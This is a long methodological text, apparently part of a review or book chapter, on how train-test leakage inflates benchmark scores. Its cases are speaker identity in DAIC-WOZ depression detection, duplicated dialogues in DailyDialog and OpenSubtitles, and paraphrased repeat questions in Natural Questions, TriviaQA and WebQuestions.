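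| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | No | 58.7% | 67.0% | 8.3 | 4.6% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | Yes | 54.8% | 54.8% | 0.0 | 10.4% |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Frozen | No | 64.5% | 76.3% | 11.8 | 96.2% |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Frozen | Yes | 55.9% | 79.6% | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Fine-tuned | No | 70.3% | 98.3% | 28.0 | 95.0% |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Fine-tuned | Yes | 66.6% | 96.5% | 29.9 | 88.7% |

The fine-tuned wav2vec model with a linear classifier scored 97.7% on speakers it had trained on and 58.7% on the same test segments when those speakers were new. Replacing one-seventh of the training data produced this difference. Yeh and colleagues cite two published systems, with accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5%, as examples of recent success on datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. Their model reached that range only on speakers it had trained on. This is a reason to check how the published systems split their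 data, but it doesn't show that those splits leaked.

### Speaker recognition and the attempt to remove it

All the models with large gaps could also identify the speaker, while the XLS-R models rarely could and had small gaps. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the high scores come from recognising people. The evidence is suggestive, but the XLS-R models may have trained badly. They did poorly at everything, and a model that learns little will neither recognise speakers nor score higher when the same speakers are in both the training and test data.

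Among the wav2vec models, recognising speakers was not enough for a high score on depression. The frozen linear model's features identified the speaker 95.9% of the time, but the model scored only 76.8% on depression. The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at identifying speakers but scored 21 points higher on depression. The likely reason is that a single linear layer can't separate 38 voices into two arbitrary groups, even though the frozen features keep every voice distinct. Fine-tuning can rearrange the features until the depressed speakers are on one side.

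Running the shuffling test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues on set B would answer the question more directly. If accuracy stayed near 97% with shuffled labels, recognising people would be enough to explain the score.

Adversarial training was meant to remove the shortcut. It adds a second classifier that is trained to identify the speaker from the main model's features. The training algorithm reverses the sign of this classifier's gradients before passing them back to the main model, so the main model learns to make speakers harder to identify while still learning to predict depression.

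In the fine-tuned linear model, this cut speaker recognition from 91.0% to 67.3%, but accuracy with familiar speakers fell only from 97.7% to 94.8%. The gap between familiar and new speakers narrowed from 38.9 to 32.4 points, but in the fine-tuned SLS model it widened slightly. The gap may persist partly because a model can predict a familiar speaker's label without identifying the exact speaker. If it confuses two depressed participants with each other, its speaker recognition gets worse but its depression predictions don't. Removing speaker identity also conflicts with predicting depression. Each person has one label, so any feature that predicts the label also narrows down who the speaker is, and removing all information about identity would remove the label too.

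### The floor under the scores

Accuracy of 58.7% sounds somewhat better than guessing, but the right comparison is a program that always gives the same answer. One row of the table appears to reveal what such a program would score. The fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training has an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 in both conditions. F1 combines precision (how many of the model's detections are correct) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

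F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 391 of the 714 test segments belong to one class and a model always predicts that class, its accuracy and its precision for that class are both 391/714, or 54.76%. Its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.7077. This accuracy and F1 match the reported figures to the last digit. The match strongly suggests that the model gave the same answer for every segment, though Yeh and colleagues don't give the class sizes or comment on the identical rows.

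The match also casts doubt on the F1 column, which is labelled macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes). A constant answer would have a macro F1 of only 0.35. With two classes, macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy, but the reported value does in six of the 24 results. Some of those values are probably the F1 of a single class, so accuracy is the safer measure here.

The fine-tuned linear model scores 43 points above the 54.8% baseline on speakers from its training data, but only four points above it on new speakers. The frozen linear model scores just below the baseline on new speakers. Only the SLS design's score of 70.3% suggests that the models learned something about depression that carries over to new speakers.

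Low scores on new people would not surprise clinical speech researchers. In *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*, Berisha and Liss (2024) rank health conditions by how directly they affect speech and put depression in the least direct group. They think speech alone is unlikely ever to support a highly accurate diagnosis, because symptoms differ between patients and fatigue or anxiety can change the voice in similar ways. The experiment on DAIC-WOZ therefore can't show whether the speakers' identities masked a strong signal of depression or there was no strong signal to find.

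### What 38 test speakers can establish

The test set has 714 segments but only 38 people, and Yeh and colleagues divided the participants only once. If the segments were independent, an accuracy of about 60% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If a model tends to be right or wrong about a whole person, the effective sample size is closer to 38 and the standard error is closer to eight points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, but a lead of four points over the floor could easily be chance. Even the 70.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the best of 12 results.

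Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 20 to 80 people with many related records each and no real effect to find. A statistical test that treated the records as independent found an effect in 70% to 80% of the studies, when the error rate should have been 5%. The models were always tested on new people, so a group-aware split doesn't prevent this mistake. In real smartphone data from 38 students, seven of them depressed according to a questionnaire score, Alve obtained an AUC of 0.64 with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.86.

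Small test sets make rankings unstable too. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC, an extended version of the corpus whose official test set has 56 people. The configuration that ranked first on the test set ranked 41st in cross-validation on the other 219 people. When they resampled the 56 test participants, it ranked first in only 32.3% of the resamples.

The gap between familiar and new speakers is more reliable. It is 28 to 39 points for the two fine-tuned wav2vec models without adversarial training, and both conditions use the same test segments. An unusually hard set of speakers would lower the score for new speakers, but it would not explain why training on 19 segments from each of them raises the score so much. Another draw of 38 speakers would probably still produce a large gap, though perhaps not of the same size.

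### Splitting by record or by person

In 2017, researchers disagreed in the journal *GigaScience* about how to test such models. Saeb and colleagues argued that the split should match the intended use. A program that diagnoses new patients should be tested on people absent from the training data, while one that follows a known patient can be trained on that person's earlier records and tested on later ones. They reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 had split records at random. The median error in those studies was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the studies that split by person. The studies tackled different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the experiments.

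Little objected that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one population. He supported this with a set of Parkinson's voice recordings, in which the distribution of one measurement differed between each person and the rest, but successive measurements from the same person were almost uncorrelated. He therefore thought the two scores could differ because the split by person was too pessimistic.

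Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, tested this with simulated data of the kind Little described. Each of 20 people had their own average for every measurement, and their records varied independently around it. The simulation contained no effect of disease, but a random split still gave an AUC of 0.89, entirely because the classifier learned to identify individuals. That AUC is a fair estimate of performance on new records from the same 20 people, but it is useless as an estimate for anyone else.

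A score from a split by person can be too low for other reasons, most commonly because the model trains on fewer people than the finished product will. When Saeb and colleagues tested activity recognition on 30 people, the error was 9% with half of the people held out at a time and about 7% with 30 folds. The bias was small, and using more folds reduced it. In their later study, Chaibub Neto and colleagues conceded that models trained under a split by person showed signs of underfitting. Their remedy was to recruit more people, and they found that underfitting alone could not explain the difference between the two kinds of split.

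Little also complained that scores vary widely when researchers leave out one person at a time. Varoquaux agreed that such tiny test sets are unreliable. He recommended holding out 10% to 20% of the data and repeating the split many times. The DAIC-WOZ experiment tested on 38 speakers, 20% of the participants, but did not repeat the split.

*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls it best practice to report both scores, on the grounds that one is too high and the other too low. But in the simulations by Saeb and colleagues, only the random split missed the true error by much, so averaging the two scores would make the estimate worse. Reporting both is useful mainly as a diagnostic, as Little proposed, because an unexpected gap suggests that the model is relying on identity. The DAIC-WOZ models show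 such a gap.

Little's warning that other shortcuts survive a split by person also applies to this corpus. In the official training set, 17 of the 44 women are depressed (39%) but only 14 of the 63 men (22%). A model that only detects a female voice would rank new people by risk somewhat better than chance, if the test participants follow the same pattern. Ishikawa and Duke mention that a classifier given the interviewer's words can also learn which questions tend to come up with depressed participants, such as those about their history of mental illness. Splitting by person does not prevent this, because Ellie interviews everyone.

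### Does "repeated diagnosis" describe this corpus?

Yeh and colleagues say that training set A represents an initial diagnosis and set B a repeated diagnosis, in which the training data include the patient's earlier recordings. Testing on patients who also appear in the training data is legitimate in principle. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a personalised model for brain recordings, which may train on a person's earlier data if it will be used on that person's later data.

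The test records have to come later than the training records, though. Little and colleagues include a reply from Saeb's team, who note that randomly splitting one patient's records lets a program detect a disease using information from the patient's future. Studies still make this mistake. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two studies that pooled all participants' days and split them at random, one that held out whole participants, and one that built a separate model for each person.

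DAIC-WOZ doesn't have the data to test repeated diagnosis. The "earlier recordings" in set B are other parts of the same conversation, minutes away from the test segments, with the same microphone and the same mood. Each person also has only one questionnaire score, so the label never changes. At a real second appointment, a doctor already knows the previous result and wants to find out whether the patient has recovered or relapsed. A program that recognises the patient and repeats the old diagnosis would be wrong about everyone whose condition had changed, but DAIC-WOZ has no such patients.

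In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) propose measuring this problem with "user lift", a model's improvement over a personal baseline that always predicts the person's most common state. In predicting whether a student felt stressed on a given day, the baseline was wrong 29.2% of the time and the model, which used phone location data, 29.1%. None of their six models was significantly better than its baseline. About 77% of the studies they reviewed did not compare their models with such a baseline. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports similar results for seven health datasets, where predicting a user's last answer or the average of their past answers sometimes matched or beat machine learning.

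The personal baseline is always right on DAIC-WOZ because each person has only one label, so the best model in the table, at 98.3%, has a user lift of minus 1.7 points. If set B is used to simulate follow-up visits, a model can score well on it by recalling the patient's label, which a note in the patient's file would do better.

A proper test would need at least two interviews with each person, some months apart, and enough people whose depression score crossed the threshold in between. Berisha and Liss, whom Yeh and colleagues cite for the repeated-diagnosis setting, also say that tools for monitoring patients need data collected over time and must be sensitive to small changes within a person. Researchers could then train the model on the first interviews and test it on the second. They would need a separate score for the people whose label had changed, because a model that simply repeated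 the old labels would get all of them wrong.

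## Near-identical dialogues in training and test (DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles)

DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles are collections of written conversations that researchers use to train chatbots. Many conversations in their test sets also appear in their training sets, often word for word, so a model can score well by repeating memorised replies.

DailyDialog contains 13,118 two-person dialogues from websites where people practise English, averaging about eight turns each. Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, split them at random into 11,118 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. OpenSubtitles contains film and television subtitles, and the English part of its 2018 release has 441 million sentences (Lison, Tiedemann and Kouylekov, 2018, *OpenSubtitles2018*). OpenSubtitles has no official split, so researchers make their own.

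In the simplest version of the task, the model receives one utterance (the context) and writes the next one (the response). Each pair of neighbouring utterances is one sample, so a dialogue of eight turns gives seven samples. The 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog give 6,740 samples.

### How BLEU scores a reply

Researchers usually score the replies with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed for machine translation. It measures how many of the model's words and phrases also occur in a human reference text. For single words, the precision p₁ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it, so "the" repeated seven times scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". For pairs of neighbouring words, p₂ is the share of the model's pairs that occur in the reference, and so on for longer phrases.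 BLEU-2 combines the first two:

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂).

BP penalizes short output. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. BLEU-4 uses phrases of up to four words. BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 in most dialogue papers.

If the human reply was "I am very tired today" and the model writes "I am tired", all three of the model's words occur in the reference (p₁ = 1) and one of its two word pairs does (p₂ = 0.5). The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 5/3), or 0.51, so BLEU-2 is 0.51 × √(1 × 0.5) = 0.36. Researchers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the score.

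"Exhausted, to be honest" would be just as good a reply as the reference, but its BLEU score would be 0. A conversation can continue in many ways, which *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) gives as a likely reason why BLEU agrees poorly with human judgements of dialogue. A model that has not memorised the reference therefore gets a low score, while one that has gets 100. In the weighted-average formula, a_new is close to 0 and a_seen is 100, so each percentage point of copies in the test set can add nearly a full point to the score.

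Results in the first DailyDialog paper already suggested that some test dialogues had copies in the training data. Li and colleagues tested several systems that write replies and several lookup baselines, which return the reply to the most similar context in the training data. The systems that write replies had a BLEU-4 of at most 0.009, while the lookup baselines had 0.150 to 0.194. The lookup scores also fell little from BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 (0.258 to 0.194 for the best one), as one would expect if about a fifth of the replies matched the reference completely. Li and colleagues chose BLEU for the lookup baselines because they assumed that the test replies did not occur in the training data.

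### Measuring the overlap

Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, measured how many test samples have a copy in the training data. Mou had co-written papers that reported the problem in DailyDialog in 2019 and 2020, but few researchers had taken notice. The 2022 study treats each utterance as a bag of words, which ignores word order, and defines the overlap ratio of two utterances u and v as

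R(u, v) = 2|u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|).

Here |u| and |v| are the numbers of words in the two utterances and |u ∩ v| is the number they share. The ratio is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if the utterances have none in common.

One of the study's examples pairs the training context "Do you have a fever?" with the test context "Do you have an airsickness?" Each has five words and they share three, so the ratio is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.60. The responses are "I don't know, but I feel terrible" and "I don't know. But I have a carsickness". They have seven and eight words and share five, counting "I" twice, so the ratio is 10/15, or 0.67. The overlap of the two samples is the smaller ratio, 0.60.

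Taking the smaller of the context and response overlap ratios prevents false alarms. Thousands of conversations begin with "hello", but if their responses differ, training on one doesn't help a model with another. Wen, Luo and Mou compare each test sample with every training sample and keep the highest overlap.

By this measure, 23.15% of the DailyDialog test samples and 34.49% of the OpenSubtitles test samples are identical to a training sample. Others are nearly identical. In one DailyDialog pair, the test version only adds the speaker labels "A" and "B" in front of the sentences, which lowers the overlap to 0.80. The ratio would miss a reworded copy, but some other methods can find one, such as the embedding clusters that Pešán and colleagues used on CLSE.

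### Where the copies came from

English-learning websites probably share teaching material, so a crawler that visits several of them collects the same dialogue more than once. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, but they list that step before automatic spelling correction, so two copies that differed only by a typo could have passed the check and become identical afterwards. Different speaker labels could also have hidden copies from an exact-match search.

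OpenSubtitles identifies each film by its IMDb number, and different versions of a film have different numbers. The South Korean film *My Sassy Girl* (2001) and its American remake (2008) share much of their dialogue, but a split by IMDb number can put one in training and the other in test.

Remakes alone are unlikely to explain why a third of the test samples have copies in the training set. The English part of the 2018 release has 447,000 subtitle files for 140,000 films and episodes, or about three files for each. If a researcher splits the files without grouping them by film, one transcription of a film can end up in the training set and another in the test set. Stock exchanges such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome" also count as identical samples, even when they come from unrelated films.

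### What happened when the copies were gone

To measure the effect on scores, Wen, Luo and Mou trained T5-small, a pre-trained language model, on the original training data. They scored it on the original test set and again after removing every test sample with an overlap above 0.80.

| Dataset | Identical test samples | BLEU-2, original test set | BLEU-2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 23.15% | about 34 | about 8 |
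| OpenSubtitles | 34.49% | about 15 | about 3 |

More than three-quarters of each score came from the copies. Both columns are for the same trained model, so a smaller training set can't explain the drop, though it might in some of the speech experiments.

The weighted average can be used to estimate how many copies the model had memorised. If it scores 100 on those and 8 on everything else, a total of 34 means that it had memorised 26/92, or about 28%, of the test samples. This is a little above the share of identical samples in DailyDialog, so the model had apparently memorised nearly all of them and some near-copies. The same calculation for OpenSubtitles gives 12/97, or about 12%, which is only a third of the share of identical samples. The OpenSubtitles training set is 15 times as large, and a small model needs far longer to memorise it. Both estimates are rough because BLEU pools word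 counts instead of averaging over samples.

Individual replies also show memorisation. Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model answered "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which exactly matches the reference. Nothing in the context indicates that the other speaker is called Bob or has a team. The study's OpenSubtitles example, in which the model answers a line about a Hobbit by addressing Gandalf, is less conclusive because the model might have learned about Gandalf elsewhere.

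### Scores that rise for a thousand epochs

Developers often stop training when the score no longer improves, but on the original OpenSubtitles test set, BLEU-2 was still rising after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). With every epoch, the model memorised a few more training samples, and it gave a perfect answer whenever one of them also appeared in the test set.

The published score therefore depends on when the researchers stopped training. Wen, Luo and Mou mention two 2021 papers that report BLEU-2 scores on OpenSubtitles, 9.8 from Wang and colleagues and 32.6 from Sun and colleagues. By the weighted average, a model that had memorised every identical sample would score about 36. But OpenSubtitles has no standard split, so the two papers may also have used different test data.

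### Cleaning and re-splitting

The simplest remedy is to delete the copies from the test set, but this would shrink the validation and test sets of both corpora and make the scores noisier. Wen, Luo and Mou instead cleaned each corpus as a whole and then split it again:

1. They treated a whole dialogue in DailyDialog, or a whole film in OpenSubtitles, as one unit.
2. For each unit, they calculated the overlap ratio with every other unit in the corpus and kept the highest value. A unit has no separate context and response, so this step needs no minimum.
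3. If that value exceeded a threshold, they deleted the unit and kept the one it overlapped with most.
4. They recalculated the ratios and repeated the deletion until no unit exceeded the threshold, because a dialogue can have several copies.
5. They divided the remaining units into training, validation and test sets.
6. They cut the units into contexts and responses, and removed any pairs that were still exactly the same, such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome".

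The single-turn version of DailyDialog shrank by 18%, from 89,861 samples to 73,554. The test set grew from 6,740 samples to 6,955.

The method can leave some copies behind. If two dialogues share three lines and differ in the other five, their overall ratio may be too low for step 3, and step 6 removes the shared lines only if they are exactly the same. The ratio is also imprecise for whole films, since any two long scripts share thousands of common words.

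Splitting a corpus by dialogue before cutting the dialogues into samples matters even when the corpus has no duplicates. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied models that predict what kind of utterance comes next, such as a question or an offer, from the five utterances before it. Neighbouring samples from one dialogue share most of their text. When the researchers deliberately put some of a test dialogue's samples in the training data, a simple classifier tended to copy the label of the neighbouring sample. This raised its score when the next utterance was of the same kind as the last and lowered it when the kind changed. When they gave two larger language models examples from the test dialogue, the gains and losses nearly cancelled and overall accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points, so an unchanged score doesn't show that a split is clean.

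### Published systems against plain baselines

Wen, Luo and Mou then trained six models on the cleaned data. Two of them, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, were recent systems whose developers had reported state-of-the-art results on data with overlap. The other four are standard designs. The LSTM and the Transformer were trained only on the dialogue data, while T5-small and GPT-2 had been pretrained on large amounts of other text. In the multi-turn columns, the models received three turns of context. All figures are BLEU-2.

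| Model | DailyDialog, single-turn | DailyDialog, multi-turn | OpenSubtitles, single-turn | OpenSubtitles, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.56 | 7.06 | 5.31 | 4.74 |
| Transformer | 7.33 | 7.35 | 4.89 | 4.64 |
| T5-small | 8.74 | 9.49 | 6.76 | 7.38 |
| GPT-2 | 7.67 | 8.55 | 7.02 | 7.26 |
| AdaLabel | 6.72 | 6.13 | 5.66 | 5.75 |
| DialogBERT | 5.42 | 6.34 | 3.29 | 3.90 |

Both published systems, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, scored below T5-small and GPT-2 in every column. AdaLabel had no pre-training, so the plain Transformer is a fairer comparison for it. The Transformer beat AdaLabel on DailyDialog and lost to it on OpenSubtitles. DialogBERT came last in three of the four columns, but it picked words partly at random, which tends to lower BLEU. The other models always chose the most likely next word, but DialogBERT produced only generic replies that way.

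Wen, Luo and Mou conclude that the systems led in published results largely because they had memorised copies. The reversal fits this explanation, but they did not run all six models on the original split, which would have shown whether the copies alone changed the ranking.

The cleaned scores are also weak evidence about which model makes the best chatbot. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) compared BLEU-4 with human ratings on another dialogue dataset and found a correlation of −0.883, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get worse ratings. Removing the copies makes the score a fair measure of word overlap on new conversations, but that overlap may not reflect how good the chatbot is.

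### Whole dialogues and single exchanges

Wen, Zhang and Tan found no duplicates in IEMOCAP when they fingerprinted whole dialogues. In DailyDialog, however, they found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues and 101 of the 1,000 validation dialogues had an exact copy in the training set. The random split put 85% of the dialogues in training, so if each duplicated dialogue has one copy, these counts suggest that about one in seven dialogues in the corpus has a duplicate.

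The share of 13.4% is lower than the 23.15% from 2022 because a fingerprint matches only if two whole dialogues are identical, while the 2022 count needs only one utterance and its reply to match. If a website shortened a dialogue or changed its ending, the fingerprints no longer match, but most of the exchanges are still copies.

The 23.15% share is about 1,560 of the 6,740 test exchanges. If the 134 duplicated dialogues are of average length, they contain about 900 of those 1,560. The other 660 or so are stock phrases or belong to dialogues that only partly match a training dialogue.

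Wen, Zhang and Tan deleted the 134 dialogues and describe the remaining 866 as duplicate-free. By this estimate, about 11% of the remaining exchanges still have an exact copy in the training data, not counting near-copies. Their emotion-forecasting models beat a simple baseline most clearly on DailyDialog, with an AUC 0.16 to 0.17 higher. The baseline relies on how often one emotion follows another and has little capacity to memorise dialogues, so leftover copies would help the models more. Scoring the models separately on exchanges without an exact copy would show whether leftover copies account for any of the lead.

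### Use of the original split since the cleaning

The cleaned version has been public since 2022, but researchers still train on the original. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a language model to predict what a person will say next. They report 76,052 training examples, the same number as in the uncleaned data, and don't mention duplicates. Training on the human replies raised the average log-probability the model gave the true reply from −3.56 to −1.72 (closer to zero is better). Some of that gain may come from test dialogues that also appear, nearly unchanged, in the training data.

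The inflation is probably much smaller than in the T5-small experiment. With the batch size and four processors they list, 1,000 training steps come to only about three epochs, which leaves little time for memorising. Leakage also can't explain their main finding, that the models they trained to score well with an automatic judge predicted the human replies worse than the untrained model did, at −4.4 and −10.2.

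*Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) also uses the public split. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) makes a new split, but from all 13,118 dialogues, including the copies. About 90% of its samples are for training, so under a random split, a test dialogue's copy would be even more likely to be in the training set than under the original split.

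Overlap between DailyDialog's original training and test sets cannot raise the scores of models that never train on the rest of the corpus. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) used the original test set this way, testing general-purpose language models without further training. The models may still have been pre-trained on text from the English-learning websites that DailyDialog was drawn from, and no new split of DailyDialog would remove that exposure.

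## Reworded questions in question-answering tests (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions)

In Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three tests of factual question answering, about three in ten test questions also appeared in the training data in different words. A search for exact copies would have caught much of the leakage in DailyDialog, but it would have found nothing in these tests.

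Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, with short answers that paid workers marked in Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, and WebQuestions from Google's search suggestions. Natural Questions and TriviaQA have about 79,000 training questions each, and WebQuestions has 3,778. All three used random splits, and no question appears twice in exactly the same words. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) was the first paper to count the reworded repeats in these tests.

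### Finding repeats through their answers

Lewis and colleagues counted a test question as repeated if a training question had the same meaning and answer. Because they did not trust a program to decide this, they had three expert annotators judge 1,000 random questions from each test set.

The annotators could not compare 1,000 test questions with 79,000 training questions by eye. A repeated question must have the same answer, so they read only the training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it or formed part of it. If there were more than 50 of these, they read the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. If there were none, the test question counted as new.

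Searching for questions with the same answer can find repeats that are worded very differently. "Who led the conquest of the incas in south america" and "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru" share only the words "who", "the" and "in", but the answer to both is Francisco Pizarro.

Two annotators judged the same 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them. If each had marked a random third of the questions, they would have agreed on about 56%. Lewis and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound because the search misses a repeat if the two answers are written too differently.

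| Test set | Question also occurs in training, reworded | Answer also occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

A recurring answer is not a fault in itself, because many different questions can have the answer "David Bowie". TriviaQA has the highest share of recurring answers partly because it lists 13.7 accepted versions of each answer on average, against 1.2 in Natural Questions, which makes a match more likely.

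The repeated questions are a more serious problem. Of 100 pairs that Lewis and colleagues checked, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" appears in training as "who played pink in the movie the wall". Recognising another 14 pairs took some skill with paraphrases, and the other five took more than that. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 near-duplicates each in the training data, presumably because many people search for the same facts.

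Some of the WebQuestions pairs are less similar in meaning. One matches a question about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, which is a different title. The 27.5% figure may therefore slightly overstate the share of true paraphrases, but a model that copied the training answer would still have scored a point.

### Sorting the test questions into three groups

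Lewis and colleagues then divided the test questions into three groups: repeats of training questions, new questions whose answer occurs in the training data, and new questions whose answer never occurs there. They scored existing models on each group. In Natural Questions, the groups make up 32.5%, 31.1% (63.6 minus 32.5) and 36.4% of the test.

RAG, DPR and FiD search Wikipedia for relevant passages and base their answers on them, while T5-11B and BART answer only from what they learned in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. The last two rows are lookup baselines, which return the answer to the most similar training question.

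| Model | Whole test | Repeated question | New question, answer in training | New question, answer not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by embedding | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

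RAG and BART are only three points apart on repeated questions, but RAG leads by about 24 points on the other two groups. BART almost never gives a correct answer that was absent from its training data. Its total score is a bit more than half of RAG's, but on all new questions combined, RAG gets about 29% right and BART about 5%.

T5-11B, which is much larger than BART, scored highest on the repeated questions. Its score may be slightly too high because it also trained on the development questions, which Lewis and colleagues had left out of their search for repeats.

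### Why the groups do not add up to the reported total

The weighted average used earlier extends to three groups. For RAG it gives

0.325 × 70.7 + 0.311 × 34.9 + 0.364 × 24.8 = 23.0 + 10.9 + 9.0 = 42.9,

which is 1.6 points below the reported 44.5. The total covers all 3,610 test questions, but annotators had checked only 1,000 of them for repeats, so the scores on repeated questions must come from that sample. The score on a random sample of this size would typically differ from the score on the full test by a little over one point, so a gap of 1.6 is unremarkable.

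The same calculation gives a result 0.6 to 2.5 points too low for all seven models. The gap is largest for the two lookup baselines, which can answer almost nothing correctly except repeated questions. The full test set therefore probably has a slightly higher proportion of repeated questions than the annotated sample.

By the same calculation, repeated questions account for 23.0 of RAG's 42.9 points, or just over half, and 22.0 of BART's 25.4 points, or 86%.

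### Answering with the nearest training question

Lewis and colleagues built the two lookup baselines to find out how well a system could score by relying only on repeated questions. One needs no training and measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight. The other compares embeddings from DPR's search component.

The embedding baseline scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, slightly above BART's 26.5%, and 28.9% on TriviaQA, clearly above BART's 26.7%. On WebQuestions it scored 26.4%, below BART's 27.4%. Although BART had trained on the same questions and has far more parameters, it did little or no better than plain lookup on these tests.

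On repeated questions, the embedding baseline scored higher than the full DPR system, which searches Wikipedia, in TriviaQA (81.5% to 80.4%) and WebQuestions (78.8% to 74.1%). But the baseline missed about three in ten repeated questions in Natural Questions, probably because the most similar question is sometimes about something else.

Looking up stored questions can also be a sensible way to answer new ones if the store is large enough. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested RePAQ, which searches 65 million automatically generated question-answer pairs. RePAQ scored 47.3% on Natural Questions, above RAG's 44.5%. The lookup baselines of 2020 failed on new questions because they could copy answers only from the training questions.

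### What sorting can and cannot separate

Sorting a test set, unlike splitting the data again, doesn't require retraining the models. For the published models, Lewis and colleagues needed only the answers each had already given, which they got from the developers. As in the DailyDialog test, the same model is scored on every group, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference between the groups.

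But the groups contain different questions, and the repeated ones may be easier. A question that several people typed into Google is probably about something well known, with a clear Wikipedia article. Liu and colleagues found that DPR's search component put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 89.5% of the repeated questions and about 75% of the new ones. The repeated questions may have been easier, but the component had also trained on reworded versions of them, which could explain the gap too.

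Differences in question difficulty alone can't explain BART's scores. On new questions whose answers occur in training, RAG was right 34.9% of the time and BART 10.2%, but on repeated questions the two scored nearly the same. If repeated questions were just easier, RAG's accuracy should have risen about as much as BART's.

Researchers could check this more cleanly by giving the same groups of questions to a model that never trained on the dataset. Any advantage it had on the repeated questions would measure how much easier they are, and researchers could subtract it from the trained models' gap between repeated and new questions. Without that check, the score on new questions may underestimate future performance, as it did for the purchase records described earlier.

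Liu and colleagues also studied what makes a new question hard. They broke each question into parts, such as the verb and the people or things it names, and sorted the new questions by whether training contained all the parts. RAG scored lower on questions that combined familiar parts in a new way (30.4%) than on questions naming something absent from the training questions (37.7%). Among the new combinations, models that search Wikipedia did worse when the question named something that came up often in training. Familiar subjects therefore do not always make questions easy, which slightly weakens the case that repeats are easier.

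### The old tests since 2025

The best language models now do so well on these tests that the scores are of little use for judging them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, call TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated. Researchers still use both to train and test smaller models, especially search agents, which learn to run several searches before answering.

*Search-R1* (2025) established the usual setup, which trains on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and tests on seven datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) uses the same setup, with 169,615 training questions and 51,713 test questions. Models are therefore still trained on Natural Questions and tested on a set that contains reworded versions of its training questions.

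Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in this set-up in *Dr. Free*. They counted a test question as similar to a training question if the two shared an answer and had a word overlap of at least 0.6 (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair). They found 1,108 such questions, or 2.1% of the test, and 14 exact matches.

This figure is compatible with the much higher 32.5% from 2020. Natural Questions supplies only 3,610 of the 51,713 test questions, and 32.5% of those is about 1,170. Most of the 1,108 could therefore be in Natural Questions, where they would make up nearly a third of the test, though Qian and colleagues don't break the count down by dataset. Their measure also misses many rewordings. For example, the 2020 study pairs "Who has scored more goals in the premier league" with "most goals scored by a premier league player", but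 these share only four of 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.31.

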